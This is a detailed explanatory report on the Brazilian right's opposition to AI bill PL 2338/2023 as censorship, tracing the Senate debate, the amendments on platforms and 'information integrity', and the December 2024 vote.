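# The Brazilian right's opposition to the AI bill PL 2338/2023 as censorship

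## What is Bill 2338, and who on the right opposed it?

Bill 2338 of 2023 (Projeto de Lei 2338/2023) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It would ban a few uses of AI, set duties for a longer list of risky uses, give rights to the people affected by them, and create a network of regulators to enforce the rules. The Federal Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025.

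Much of the Brazilian right opposed all or part of the bill, especially the small free-market party Novo and legislators aligned with Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022. They complained that it would slow innovation and open the way to censorship. But the right was divided, and Eduardo Gomes, the senator who wrote the text that passed, belongs to Bolsonaro's own Liberal Party (Partido Liberal).

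### From the jurists to the Senate floor

In February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, a centrist who was then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of jurists to work out what an AI law should contain. The jurists delivered their report that December. The journalist Martins (2025) writes in *Brazil’s AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* that they recommended a risk-based law, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do. In May 2023 Pacheco filed Bill 2338, which included much of their draft.

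The Senate then created a temporary committee on AI, on 15 August 2023, to examine this and other AI bills. Carlos Viana of the Podemos party chaired it, and Marcos Pontes of the Liberal Party was vice-chair. Gomes became rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report and the revised text on which the members vote. He presented a first report in June 2024 and kept revising it until December. The committee approved his substitute text, a complete rewrite of the bill, on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it five days later. Both votes were symbolic, meaning the Senate did not record how each member voted, though members could state their opposition aloud.

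Several opponents said they had not had time to read the bill, so the length of the Senate's debate became a point of contention. Gomes told the floor on 5 December that the text came out of 520 days of debate and more than 80 public hearings (transcript, Senado Federal, *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária*, 2024). Martins counts 24 committee meetings and 14 public hearings. The committee's own numbering of its meetings also ends at 24, so Gomes was probably counting more than formal sittings. Even by the lower count, the bill was not rushed, although its final wording was only days old.

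The text also changed a great deal as the bill advanced, and some of the changes went against what its critics wanted. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) listed fourteen high-risk uses, which did not include recommendation systems (the AI that internet platforms use to select, rank, spread and moderate content). Its principles also did not include "information integrity", the bill's later term for the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information. The committee added both when it rewrote the bill, under a rapporteur from Bolsonaro's party, and both became main targets of the censorship charge.

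### How the bill works

The text that went to the Senate floor sorts AI systems by risk. The fullest account in English comes from Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation that helped with the jurists' draft and campaigned for the bill, so their praise needs some discount, but their description of the provisions is detailed. At the top of the scale are uses that the bill bans as an excessive risk:

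- inducing people to act in ways that harm their own or other people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same effect;
- predicting from personality traits or past behaviour whether someone will commit a crime;
- making or spreading material that depicts the sexual abuse of children;
- scoring of citizens by public authorities, where it controls access to goods, services or public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way;
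- autonomous weapons;
- live biometric identification at a distance in public places, such as facial recognition in a street.

The last ban has wide exceptions. Police may use live identification in a criminal investigation with a judge's authorisation, to find victims and missing people, to catch someone committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, or to recapture fugitives.

Unlike the banned systems, high-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. The list has twelve entries, including AI that runs critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, selects students, screens job applicants, decides who receives essential services or welfare, ranks emergency calls, helps judges establish facts, supports medical diagnosis, drives vehicles on public roads or assesses people at the border. Several entries have a threshold. A system for student selection, for instance,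 counts as high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the result. Regulators may add new uses to the list after weighing how likely and how severe the harm would be.

A company that puts a high-risk system on the market must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. It can choose its own method, but it has to examine the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that would reduce the risks, and whether those measures work. Its obligations depend on whether it is the system's developer, its distributor, or the "applicator" who uses it. Pacheco's original bill also required companies to classify the risk of their own systems in a preliminary assessment, but this step had become voluntary by December 2024.

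The bill would give anyone affected by an AI system the right to know they are dealing with one, the right to privacy, and the right to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems would also have the right to an explanation of a decision, to contest it, and to have a human review it. The bill limits the right to an explanation to protect trade secrets, and limits all three of these rights to what is technically feasible. It would also require labels on synthetic content and make companies pay copyright holders whose work they use to train AI, which Martins thinks is perhaps the bill's most distinctive provision.

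The SIA, a national system for AI regulation and governance coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD), would enforce the law. Pacheco's bill had given the job to a single central authority. In mid-2024 Gomes replaced this with a system built around existing regulators, such as the Central Bank and those for telecommunications, health products and aviation. Under the later design, the ANPD would have full powers to regulate and punish only in economic activities that have no regulator of their own, according to the left-wing news outlet Brasil de Fato. Fines could reach R$50 million (about US$8 million at the time) per infraction, depending on the corporate group's gross revenue. Most provisions would take effect two years after publication, according to *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024), a summary by the law firm Loeser e Hadad Advogados.

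The bill is structured like the European Union's AI Act but spreads obligations more widely. Martins cites an analysis by the think tank ITS Rio that found 56 obligations in the November 2024 version, more than half of them falling equally on developers, distributors and applicators. Most obligations in the European law fall on developers alone.

### The lighter bill from the Chamber

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had already approved a different AI bill, Bill 21/2020, in September 2021, while Bolsonaro was president. The bill, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, has ten articles. As Gomes (2024) summarises them in *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, they define AI, set out objectives, foundations and principles, and give guidelines for public authorities, leaving regulation to the technical bodies of each sector. The bill does not list banned or high-risk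 uses or include a schedule of fines.

Bill 21/2020 states values and leaves existing regulators to apply them, while Bill 2338 lists categories of AI use and sets obligations for each. Zanatta and Rielli recall that much of the private sector preferred the first approach in 2021 and 2022. The two objected that a law without specific rules for the dangerous cases would have no effect. The SIA brought the bills closer by giving sector regulators a role again, but Bill 2338 kept its obligations. The Senate shelved Bill 21/2020 when it passed Bill 2338, so the deputies got back a much more demanding bill than the one they had sent.

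### The opponents

Most of the Liberal Party's critics tried to change the bill rather than defeat it. Marcos Rogério, a senator for Rondônia, did this most effectively. In July 2024 he asked to postpone the committee's debate and vote, and he later filed amendments on online speech, copyright and labour protections. Gomes accepted several of them. On 5 December Rogério spoke in favour of the amended bill, telling the committee that regulation was necessary as long as it did not stifle the technology (Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). He still thought copyright belonged in a separate law.

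Pontes, a former astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister, proposed a complete replacement of 22 articles that put more weight on public funding, training and cybersecurity. It still regulated AI, grading systems by risk and setting obligations for each level, under an authority that the federal government would choose. In July 2024 he told Congresso em Foco, a political news site, that there was no "hurry" to regulate. Carlos Portinho, a senator for Rio de Janeiro, proposed narrower changes. According to a Senado Federal supplement to the rapporteur's report, one of his amendments would have matched each company's obligations to its place in the supply chain and to the stage of the system's life.

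Outright opposition was smaller. Four senators declared themselves against the bill on 10 December 2024:

| Senator | Party | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Eduardo Girão | Novo | Senator for Ceará, outside the AI committee |
| Hamilton Mourão | Republicanos | Retired general, Bolsonaro's vice-president |
| Cleitinho | Republicanos | Senator for Minas Gerais |
| Magno Malta | Liberal Party | Senator for Espírito Santo, long active against child abuse online |

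Congresso em Foco named only the first three in its report of the vote, but Malta's name is in the official log of the bill's passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Leaving him out makes it look as if no Liberal Party senator opposed the bill to the end.

The division between amenders and opponents is not strict. Girão filed an amendment on the day of the vote. Five days earlier, he had credited Gomes with improving the text a good deal but asked for at least two more weeks to study it. Malta had supported that request and praised Pacheco for taking up the subject.

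Other conservatives wanted the law. Izalci Lucas of the Liberal Party thanked Gomes for accepting ten amendments and said the text met his concerns about limits on innovation. Damares Alves of Republicanos, another former minister of Bolsonaro's, acknowledged her colleagues' worries about free expression but told the Senate on 5 December that the country needed an answer quickly, for the sake of children. The Senado Federal transcript shows that Dr. Hiran, of the right-wing Progressistas, worried that people who had not read the text would accuse its supporters of voting to restrict freedoms.

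### Earlier disputes over online speech

Hiran had reason to expect this, because by late 2024 Brazilians had been arguing about internet censorship along party lines for more than five years.

The oldest dispute concerns the Supreme Court's "fake news inquiry". In March 2019 the court's president, Dias Toffoli, opened an investigation into false news, threats and defamation aimed at the court and its members, without a request from prosecutors. He chose Justice Alexandre de Moraes to run it. A month later Moraes ordered the magazine *Crusoé* to take down an article about Toffoli, then withdrew the order within days. The full court upheld the inquiry in June 2020 by ten votes to one. Many of its targets were Bolsonaro's allies, and in August 2021 Moraes added Bolsonaro. On the morning the AI bill reached the floor, Girão called Moraes a "national censor" who could accuse, investigate, judge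 and convict. His account is partisan and leaves out the full court's decision, but some lawyers who have no sympathy for Bolsonaro share the underlying objection that a court should not investigate offences against itself.

Congress also fought over Bill 2630/2020, the "Fake News Bill", which would have required large platforms to be transparent and moderate content. The Senate passed it in June 2020. In the Chamber, its opponents on the right called it the "Censorship Bill", and technology companies campaigned publicly against it. Martins describes how Google put a message on its Brazilian home page claiming that the bill would confuse people about what was true, and how Meta bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. The bill's supporters withdrew it from a planned vote in May 2023 because they lacked support, and the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, set it aside in April 2024. The censorship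 label had therefore already helped to stop one technology bill by the time senators were finishing work on Bill 2338.

Moraes then suspended X, Elon Musk's social network, nationwide on 30 August 2024. X had refused to obey his orders to block accounts and had closed its Brazilian office, which left it without the legal representative that the law requires. A five-judge panel of the court unanimously confirmed the suspension. Moraes lifted it on 8 October, two days after the first round of the municipal elections, once X had complied with the orders, paid its fines and appointed a representative. Girão saw the suspension as persecution of a company for disobeying illegal orders, while the court treated it as the enforcement of Brazilian law against a company that had ignored it.

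The fourth dispute, over when platforms are liable for what their users post, was under way in the Supreme Court while the senators voted. Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law of 2014, made platforms liable only if they disobeyed a court order to remove a post. In late November 2024 the court began hearing a case on whether that article was constitutional. Rogério raised the case in the committee on 5 December, arguing that only elected representatives had the legitimacy to regulate such matters.

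On 26 June 2025, six months after the Senate passed Bill 2338, the court held article 19 partly unconstitutional by eight votes to three. Platforms can now be liable if they leave up unlawful content after a private notice, even without a court order. They must also act on their own initiative against the mass circulation of certain grave content, such as child sexual abuse material and incitement to terrorism. The old rule still applies to defamation and other offences against honour, for which platforms owe damages only if they disobey a court order. Two of the three dissenters, André Mendonça and Kassio Nunes Marques, were appointed by Bolsonaro.

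## Why did opponents call an AI bill censorship?

The charge rested on a few clauses about online information. In the version of Bill 2338 that Gomes presented on 28 November 2024, four features worried critics:

- The high-risk list included the AI systems of internet platforms.
- Regulators could add further uses to the list by weighing risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism.
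- A separate article linked generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to information integrity and free expression.
- Information integrity was one of the law's foundations and had its own definition.

Before the committee voted on 5 December, Gomes cut the first three and kept the fourth, as he explained to members in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Speakers did not always say which version they meant, and some of their arguments are strong against the November text but weak against the version that passed.

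### What "information integrity" means

Marcos Rogério, who had negotiated over these clauses for the Liberal Party, argued at that meeting that they were vague. He read out the bill's definition and asked who would have the power to say what is *íntegro* (sound, or whole), "reliable", "precise" or "consistent". He said such words, when applied to content, left room for every kind of interpretation and control.

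He warned of a "ministry of truth", and said the executive had already created something like one by giving a government body the power to judge what is disinformation. He did not name the body, but he probably meant a unit for the defence of democracy that President Lula's government set up in the Attorney General's Office in 2023.

Humberto Costa, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party (PT), had called the disagreement "artificial" earlier in the meeting. He said the clause concerned those who produce AI, not those who spread information. He gave the example of a person who asks an AI system for an article and gets one based on unreliable facts. That person had asked and paid for something, he argued, and the producer should at least guarantee that it was accurate.

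Costa's distinction works for chatbots, because a law can make their developers reduce invented facts without affecting what people post. But the November text also covered recommendation systems, where the distinction fails because they spread other people's words. Costa told the Senate on 10 December that he would have liked social networks to be on the high-risk list.

Other supporters did not keep to his reading either. At the same committee meeting, Randolfe Rodrigues, also of the PT, praised the principle as a way to fight deepfakes and the spread of lies. Carlos Viana, closing the debate, said that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. The bill's supporters therefore gave the phrase at least two meanings in under eighty minutes, which lends some support to Rogério's argument that nobody could be sure what it covered.

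The party had tried to clarify the term in July. PT's *Nota em apoio à regulação da inteligência artificial* (2024), a statement from its science and technology section, traced it to the OECD, the United Nations and a 2023 declaration by 30 countries, led by the Netherlands and Canada. According to the section, the term was meant to make the argument over disinformation less polarised by stressing society's right to accurate information. If this account is right, nobody invented the phrase to suit Lula's government. But Rogério's objection still stands, because a regulator that issues fines needs a narrower phrase than a diplomatic declaration does.

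Rogério told the committee that the offending text was gone, which was only partly true. In the Senado Federal transcript of 10 December, Gomes confirms that information integrity remained as a foundation, as a defined concept and in the article on reporting serious security incidents. Gomes rejected an amendment that would have deleted every mention. A foundation can influence how regulators read the rest of a law, but it does not oblige a platform to take down a post. Because the other three clauses were gone, there was also little left in the bill for the foundation to influence.

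### Does a risk assessment limit speech?

Rogério made a more lawyerly argument in an amendment dated 2 December. In it Rogério (2024), in *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, proposed that only "specific legislation" could regulate the circulation of online content where this might affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. He relied on Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that is part of Brazilian law. Under the treaty, he wrote, a limit on speech has to pass a three-part test:

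1. **Legality.** A legal norm must set out the limit clearly, expressly and in advance.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The limit must protect fundamental rights, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The limit must be strictly necessary for that aim and go no further than the aim requires.

Rogério relied only on the first part, the legality requirement. He did not argue that protecting users was an illegitimate aim or that the bill's measures were disproportionate to it. Any limit written into Bill 2338 would be set by law, since the bill would itself be a statute, so his objection must be about delegation. He read the legality requirement as ruling out any interference through rules below the level of a statute, and the November text left much to such rules. Congress would have created the duties, but regulators would have decided which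 further systems had to meet them, using criteria as broad as the democratic process.

The censorship charge depends on the bill limiting speech, which the PT denied. The party said in its statement that no clause let any institution interfere with online content, and that high-risk status only meant a platform's systems would undergo an impact assessment.

An assessment by itself does not limit speech, because it does not remove any user's posts. It might even protect speech. The company has to consider fundamental rights, including free expression, so a careful assessment should reveal a moderation system that deletes too much.

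The company must also look for measures that reduce the risks, and the regulator can fine it. If one of those risks is harm to information integrity, a platform's easiest precaution is to show disputed posts to fewer people, including lawful ones. No official would have ordered this, and the person who wrote the post might never find out. The duty would then limit speech indirectly, while the PT's assurance covers only direct interference. It would therefore matter a great deal who decided what counts as harm.

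This indirect route depended on the high-risk list, and Gomes mostly closed it by removing platforms from the list. He still let regulators add new uses without waiting for Congress, but he strengthened their duty to give reasons.

Two of the bill's main defenders conceded part of the criticism. Gomes told the committee that the entry on platforms had been "excessively generic" and that its imprecision could have had unwanted effects on free expression. Viana had insisted in June, in Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), that limits on opinion were not part of the bill and did not belong in the debate. On 10 December he repeated that the bill contained not one line of censorship. But he also said that when it looked as if the bill might introduce rules for social networks, he had suspended a committee session so that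 Gomes could remove them, because he agreed with the critics.

Congress had already failed to pass a specific law on platforms, largely because of resistance from the right, so moving the subject to a separate bill, as Rogério proposed, meant leaving it to the courts for the time being. Alessandro Vieira of the centrist MDB, who wrote the Fake News Bill, said on 10 December that judges cannot refuse to decide a case because no law covers it, and that senators who are too timid to legislate then complain about the judge who fills the gap.

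### The "superagency"

Eduardo Girão of Novo criticised the regulator. In the Senado Federal transcript of 5 December, he first referred to it at the end of a speech about the Supreme Court, when he called for an end to "superagencies" that try to say what is true. Later that morning he gave a different reason, citing unnamed free-expression organisations. He said the superagency in the AI bill could block technological progress.

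By 10 December he had added a third complaint, that the executive might make rules without congressional approval. He called the bill "disguised censorship" that could emerge later, and said the vague high-risk category would let the government intervene directly in online content. He also said that he was no expert and that senators had not yet seen the final text. The entry on platforms, which was the main support for his claim about content, had been out of the bill since the committee vote.

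"Superagency" would have suited the single authority in Pacheco's original bill better than the SIA, but the word had some basis. Social networks had no regulator of their own, so the data protection authority would probably have supervised them if platforms had gone back on the high-risk list.

The PT answered the fear of political control by pointing out that three of the authority's directors in July 2024 were military men whom Bolsonaro had nominated. A sudden takeover is difficult because directors serve staggered terms, with one seat changing each year, and the Senate must approve every nominee. But these rules would do little to reassure Bolsonaro's supporters in the long run, since each new president can still replace the directors one by one.

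Politicians on the right had conflicting objections to the SIA. Esperidião Amin, of the right-wing Progressistas, joked that when he saw its initials he thought Orwell's Big Brother was being born, "naked, toothless and an atheist". He made a narrower legal objection that, under the Constitution, only the president may initiate the creation of such a body. He dropped his challenge once Gomes agreed that the bill would only authorise the executive to set up the SIA. This change solved the constitutional problem by giving the executive more discretion, which Girão feared.

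Magno Malta, of the Liberal Party, spoke of his "great fear" of the SIA as he registered his vote against the bill. He explained that Brazil's existing agencies fail to carry out the inspections they are responsible for, and he doubted that a new one would cope with cybercrime. Malta seems to have expected the regulator to do too little, unlike Girão, who feared it would do too much.

Marcos Pontes warned the Senate that because AI touches every sector, a single law with a central agency could clash with the work of the telecommunications and health regulators. The SIA partly addresses this concern by letting sector regulators keep their own fields. Senators proposing floor amendments argued that the clauses on the data protection authority's role still concentrated too much power. Gomes rejected the amendments, saying that somebody had to cover the activities without a regulator.

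### Cost, delay and dependence

The economic argument is older than the censorship charge and came from a wider group. In November 2023 a coalition made up mostly of technology trade associations wrote to the Senate against Pacheco's original text. The signatories included the Instituto Millenium, a free-market think tank, and a body listed only as ILM, probably the Instituto Livre Mercado. *Carta aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023) does not mention censorship.

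The coalition argued that the bill would give Brazil one of the strictest AI regimes in the world and drive research away, making the country a consumer of AI when it could be a producer. The jurists had finished their report only a month after generative AI reached the Brazilian public, and their main model, the European Union's AI law, was still under negotiation. The coalition preferred the approach of Bill 21/2020. It pointed out that the civil aviation agency had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006, and suggested that the agency was the best judge of AI in aircraft.

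The point about aviation is persuasive, and the SIA later took up much of it. The evidence that regulation drives research away is weaker. The coalition noted that none of the seven leading countries in AI belonged to the European Union, but the European law was not yet in force, so it cannot explain the ranking. The letter's productivity figures are estimates of what generative AI might add to the economy, and they don't measure how much Bill 2338 would reduce that gain. The coalition did ask the Senate for a proper regulatory impact analysis, which would have been the way to assess the bill's economic effect.

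In the Senate, Pontes made the most careful version of the case. In June he said that the law should reduce the risks to citizens without restricting the development or use of AI in Brazil. He said Europe tended to restrict commercial uses while the United States tended to allow them, and asked his colleagues where they thought AI companies would go. He also warned that a use that is high-risk today might be low-risk tomorrow, or the reverse, and that Congress could not keep amending the law to reflect such changes.

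On 10 December he said a badly drawn list would hurt Brazilian start-ups, which cannot move an activity to another country as large multinational technology companies can. He also worried that if Brazil's copyright rules restricted training data more than other countries' rules did, developers would train their systems abroad on foreign data, leaving Brazilians with systems poorly suited to the country. Even so, he said he was happy that the bill had passed.

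Izalci Lucas warned that retroactive copyright payments would cause serious problems, but he argued for legislating to avoid dependence on foreign technology. He told the committee that Brazil was already late and would depend on whatever happened abroad if it did not do its "homework".

Girão said the bill was about expanding state control, suffocating innovation and leaving room for censorship. He argued that its complex bureaucracy would drive investment to friendlier countries and that it would ban mining public data. The claim about data mining was exaggerated, since the copyright chapter deals with protected works and mainly requires companies to pay for using them.

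When he asked Pacheco for a special debate before the vote, he proposed eleven organisations as witnesses. All were business associations, from data centres and software to agriculture, and none was a free-speech group. Four had signed the coalition's letter. Pacheco refused, noting that the Senate had already held such a debate on 11 June, and Gomes said he had heard the organisations at least five times each.

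Gomes responded to the economic objections by saying he had already lightened the bill. Most obligations now fell on high-risk systems, the preliminary risk assessment had become voluntary, and the law would not cover certain testing and development before a product reached the market. These changes address much of the coalition's letter and some of Pontes's concern about start-ups, but they don't help a small company whose only product is on the high-risk list. Nobody in the December debates gave a figure for the cost of compliance.

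Before the committee vote, Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were also resisting the bill. The PT accused the far right of echoing the wishes of big technology companies, and the two did want similar things on the economic points. But by 5 December, Gomes was thanking the CNI, the banking federation and São Paulo's industry federation for their support. Girão was still opposing the bill in the name of business, although part of Brazilian business had come to support it.

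### The argument within the right

Some of the sharpest disagreement was between conservatives. Gomes told the Senate on 5 December that 70 per cent of the colleagues who had questioned him or passed on news about the bill since the previous day had got it wrong. The figure was surely a guess, and he was defending the bill, but he was speaking largely about his own side. Dr. Hiran expected the bill's supporters to be accused of having "voted to control the media", and he wanted to use the days before the vote to show the public that this was false.

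The Liberal Party's leaders were mostly content. Rogerio Marinho, who had sent Rogério to the committee to work on free expression, said the text was not perfect but had improved a great deal, and promised opposition senators a technical note on what had changed. When Randolfe Rodrigues complained that people who wanted no regulation at all were stalling, Jorge Seif of the Liberal Party objected that he only wanted to read the bill before voting. Gomes, who reminded the Senate that he had been Bolsonaro's government leader in Congress for more than three years, later thanked the opposition's negotiators by name, including Bolsonaro's son Flávio.

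Damares Alves moved furthest away from the censorship argument. On 5 December, she explained her hurry by describing a teenager who had killed himself after talking to an AI system. She then backed an amendment by Rogério Carvalho of the PT that would have treated the large-scale distribution and amplification of content as high-risk on platforms that children use. The amendment would have restored, for those platforms, much of what Marcos Rogério had just persuaded Gomes to remove.

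The amendment failed. Damares said on 10 December that its supporters had come under heavy pressure that day, and that it was meant to protect children without curtailing anyone's freedom. She accepted the outcome because another bill, on children's safety online, was already before the Chamber of Deputies.

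## What did they change before the Senate vote of December 2024?

Critics on the right won most of their changes on online speech within a week. On 28 November 2024, Gomes read a new substitute text to the committee. Carlos Viana, the chair, gave senators until Monday 2 December to propose amendments, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). They filed 47 that day alone. Gomes produced another version on 3 December, and the committee postponed its vote for two days. He revised the text once more before members approved it on 5 December.

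Senators proposed 198 amendments in committee. Going by the lists in Senado Federal's log of the bill's passage, and a correction Gomes made on 10 December, he accepted 28 in full and 56 in part. Senators withdrew four, and the other 110 failed. The disputed provisions stood as follows on the three dates:

| Provision | 28 November | 5 December | 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of internet platforms on the high-risk list | Yes | No | No |
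| Threats to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or pluralism as grounds for adding high-risk uses | Yes | No | No |
| Article 31, linking generative AI to information integrity | Yes | No | No |
| Information integrity as a foundation of the law, with a definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 77, reserving rules on online content to specific legislation | No | Yes | Yes |
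| Preliminary risk assessment | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| The SIA | The bill creates it | The bill creates it | The executive may create it |

### The committee's amendments

Marcos Rogério (amendment 153), Mecias de Jesus of Republicanos (165) and Izalci Lucas (183) proposed taking the AI of internet platforms off the high-risk list, and Gomes agreed. He rejected amendments 179, by Humberto Costa of the PT, and 177, also by Jesus, which would have kept or reworded the entry. Jesus had probably filed 177 as a fallback in case Gomes refused to delete the entry.

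Amendment 153 went further than the other two. In response, Gomes also dropped the disputed grounds for adding high-risk uses and deleted Article 31.

Rogério lost on amendment 154, which dealt with a similar subject, so information integrity stayed both among the bill's foundations and in its article on reporting serious incidents.

Rogério's Amendment 157, which proposed leaving rules on online content to specific legislation, became Article 77. The news site Núcleo reported on 5 December that Gomes had rejected the amendment. Núcleo may have relied on the 3 December version, in which Gomes's list of accepted amendments did not include 157.

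Gomes had added Article 77 by the time the committee met on 5 December. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Randolfe Rodrigues of the PT said at that meeting that he wanted to debate two of the accepted amendments, 153 and 157, again on the floor. The full Senate then changed only Article 44, which concerns the SIA, so Article 77 went to the Chamber with the rest of the bill.

Gomes refused to close the high-risk list, arguing that a fixed list would soon be out of date and would give companies with risky but unlisted uses an unfair advantage over competitors whose uses were listed. But he accepted part of amendment 172, also by Jesus, which strengthened the regulators' duty to justify and account for any additions. He also added Article 78, under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needed updating. This partly met another of Rogério's amendments, 158.

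Gomes also rejected a proposal from the PT. Rogério Carvalho's amendment 189 would have treated large-scale distribution of content as high-risk on platforms that children use. Gomes said the bill already protected minors by banning AI made to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. That ban doesn't cover a system that recommends harmful but lawful videos to a child.

On labour, Gomes rejected amendment 152 from Marcos Rogério and amendments 180 and 188 from the PT, saying the text already gave minimum guarantees. On copyright, he accepted amendment 191 from Efraim Filho and parts of seven others, including Rogério's 151, but the duty to pay copyright holders stayed in the bill.

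### Lighter assessments

Most of the changes easing the risk assessment rules came before the December dispute over speech. The text of 28 November had already made the preliminary assessment a good practice with incentives, partly in response to amendment 146 by Mara Gabrilli of the centrist PSD. Izalci Lucas had persuaded Gomes to drop "large scale" as a criterion for high risk. Gomes explained that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data, so the criterion could have imposed heavy duties on many of them.

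The same version dropped the requirement for an *encarregado*, a designated officer within the company. It also widened the exemption for research and testing, but not for testing in real-world conditions.

On 5 December Gomes credited ten amendments with removing "excessive" demands from the algorithmic impact assessment. Five were by Marcos Pontes, and the others by Rogério, Lucas, Jesus, Carlos Portinho and Laércio Oliveira. This was largely a correction to earlier reports, which had omitted amendments he had already taken up.

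He rejected four newer proposals on assessments (171, 176, 182 and 195) because he thought the rules were flexible enough. He accepted part of amendment 167, which makes a system's life cycle one of the limits on regulators when they set rules for the assessment.

A researcher interviewed by Brasil de Fato objected that much had moved from "rules" to "good practices", and said that known cases of harm justified stronger governance. But impact assessments remained compulsory for high-risk systems, so the change was smaller than this criticism suggests for companies whose systems were still classed as high-risk. For platforms, losing high-risk status mattered much more than this change.

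### A video platform before and after

Under the November text, an AI system that chose what each person watched next on a large video platform would have been high-risk, so the platform would have had to carry out an impact assessment. The platform might have found, for example, that the system led teenagers from dieting advice to videos promoting eating disorders, and changed the ranking in response.

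People affected by the system would have had rights too. For example, a video maker whose work disappeared from recommendations could probably have asked for an explanation, contested the decision and requested a human review. The system would also have gone into a public database of high-risk AI. The data protection authority would probably have supervised all this.

From 5 December, the platform would have had none of these duties for its recommendation system, though it could still assess the system voluntarily. The bill's bans and its general rights for anyone affected by AI would still apply. Gomes confirmed on 10 December that human oversight, due diligence and auditability applied to every AI system, but these are broad principles and much easier to satisfy than a compulsory assessment. The platform's other uses of AI would keep their own classification, so a system that screened its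 job applicants could still be high-risk.

Under Articles 15 and 16 alone, a regulator could probably put the recommendation system back on the list. The list is open, and although the grounds about information integrity and democracy were gone, regulators could still cite other kinds of harm if they gave reasons.

The main obstacle is Article 77, which names AI for recommending content and requires specific legislation. A regulator's decision to extend a list in a general AI law is hard to describe as specific legislation. A regulator could try to argue that a narrow duty, such as protecting children from self-harm videos, would not affect free expression. Gomes gave this argument some support on 10 December, when he rejected two amendments on risks to minors partly because the articles on classification already dealt with the subject. But a platform would have a strong case in court, because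 deciding which lawful videos to recommend less often affects expression. Restoring the full set of duties would almost certainly require a new law.

### The deal on the floor

Both sides wanted to reopen parts of the text on the Senate floor. Senators filed another 45 amendments there, numbered 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin of Progressistas withdrew 14 of his own, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31, as he explained in Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024). The most important for this dispute were:

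| Amendment | Senator | Proposal | Party that requested a separate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Esperidião Amin | Delete every mention of information integrity | None |
| 217 | Humberto Costa | Put internet platforms back on the high-risk list | None |
| 218 | Humberto Costa | Restore Article 31 and the ground about information integrity and democracy | None |
| 229 | Carlos Portinho | Change or delete copyright rules | Liberal Party |
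| 239 | Esperidião Amin | Add criteria for high-risk status and curb the data protection authority's powers | Progressistas |
| 243 | Rogério Carvalho and others, including Damares Alves | Add protections against AI that poses risks to minors | PT |
| 244 | Eduardo Girão | Curb the data protection authority's powers | None |

Girão's amendment was narrower than his speeches: it would have changed one clause on the authority's role as coordinator and deleted Article 47, which made the authority responsible for activities that had no regulator of their own. Costa's amendments would have reversed most of what Marcos Rogério had won, but Gomes's account of the floor amendments included none against Article 77. If Costa's amendments had passed, the bill would have listed platforms' recommendation systems as high-risk, while Article 77 would still have reserved their regulation for a different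 law.

A request for a separate vote lets senators decide on one amendment apart from the main text. Gomes said the parties had agreed to withdraw all such requests when Pacheco postponed the floor vote from 5 to 10 December. Portinho asked him to confirm that everyone would do so, then withdrew the request for amendment 229. Carvalho withdrew the request for 243, and Amin withdrew the one for 239.

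The deal protected the copyright chapter, which was very important to the PT, and kept the right's gains on online speech. It also let senators avoid taking a recorded position on either.

In return, Amin also got the change to Article 44 that left the creation of the SIA to the executive. Another of his requests was a list of uses that should not count as high-risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and work that prepares for a human assessment. Gomes told Amin that he had accepted his suggestions, but only the change to Article 44 was announced before the vote.

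The Senate approved the substitute text by symbolic vote, with Weverton of the centre-left PDT presiding. He named Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Cleitinho as opposed, and Magno Malta registered his opposition a few minutes later. Of the first three, only Girão spoke in the debate on the bill. The remaining amendments lapsed without separate votes. No member had stated opposition when the committee voted on 5 December.

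### Who caused the changes?

Gomes said he took platforms off the list to protect free expression. But a week earlier, on 28 November, he had presented the classification rules as an improvement partly because they took free expression into account. He may have been persuaded that the clause's wording was too vague, but the speed of the reversal suggests that he also needed the votes.

Opposition senators Rogério, Jesus and Lucas signed the decisive amendments. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes, the rapporteur, had also removed two clauses on information integrity at the opposition's request. A critic told the outlet that this removal was the deal that allowed the bill to advance, because Gomes's Bolsonarist base was pressing for it.

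Rogério's account is consistent with a bargain. He told the committee that he had worked hard to get information integrity out of the text and that, out of respect for Gomes's position, he had not insisted on his copyright amendment. Girão still opposed the bill but credited Rogério with improving it.

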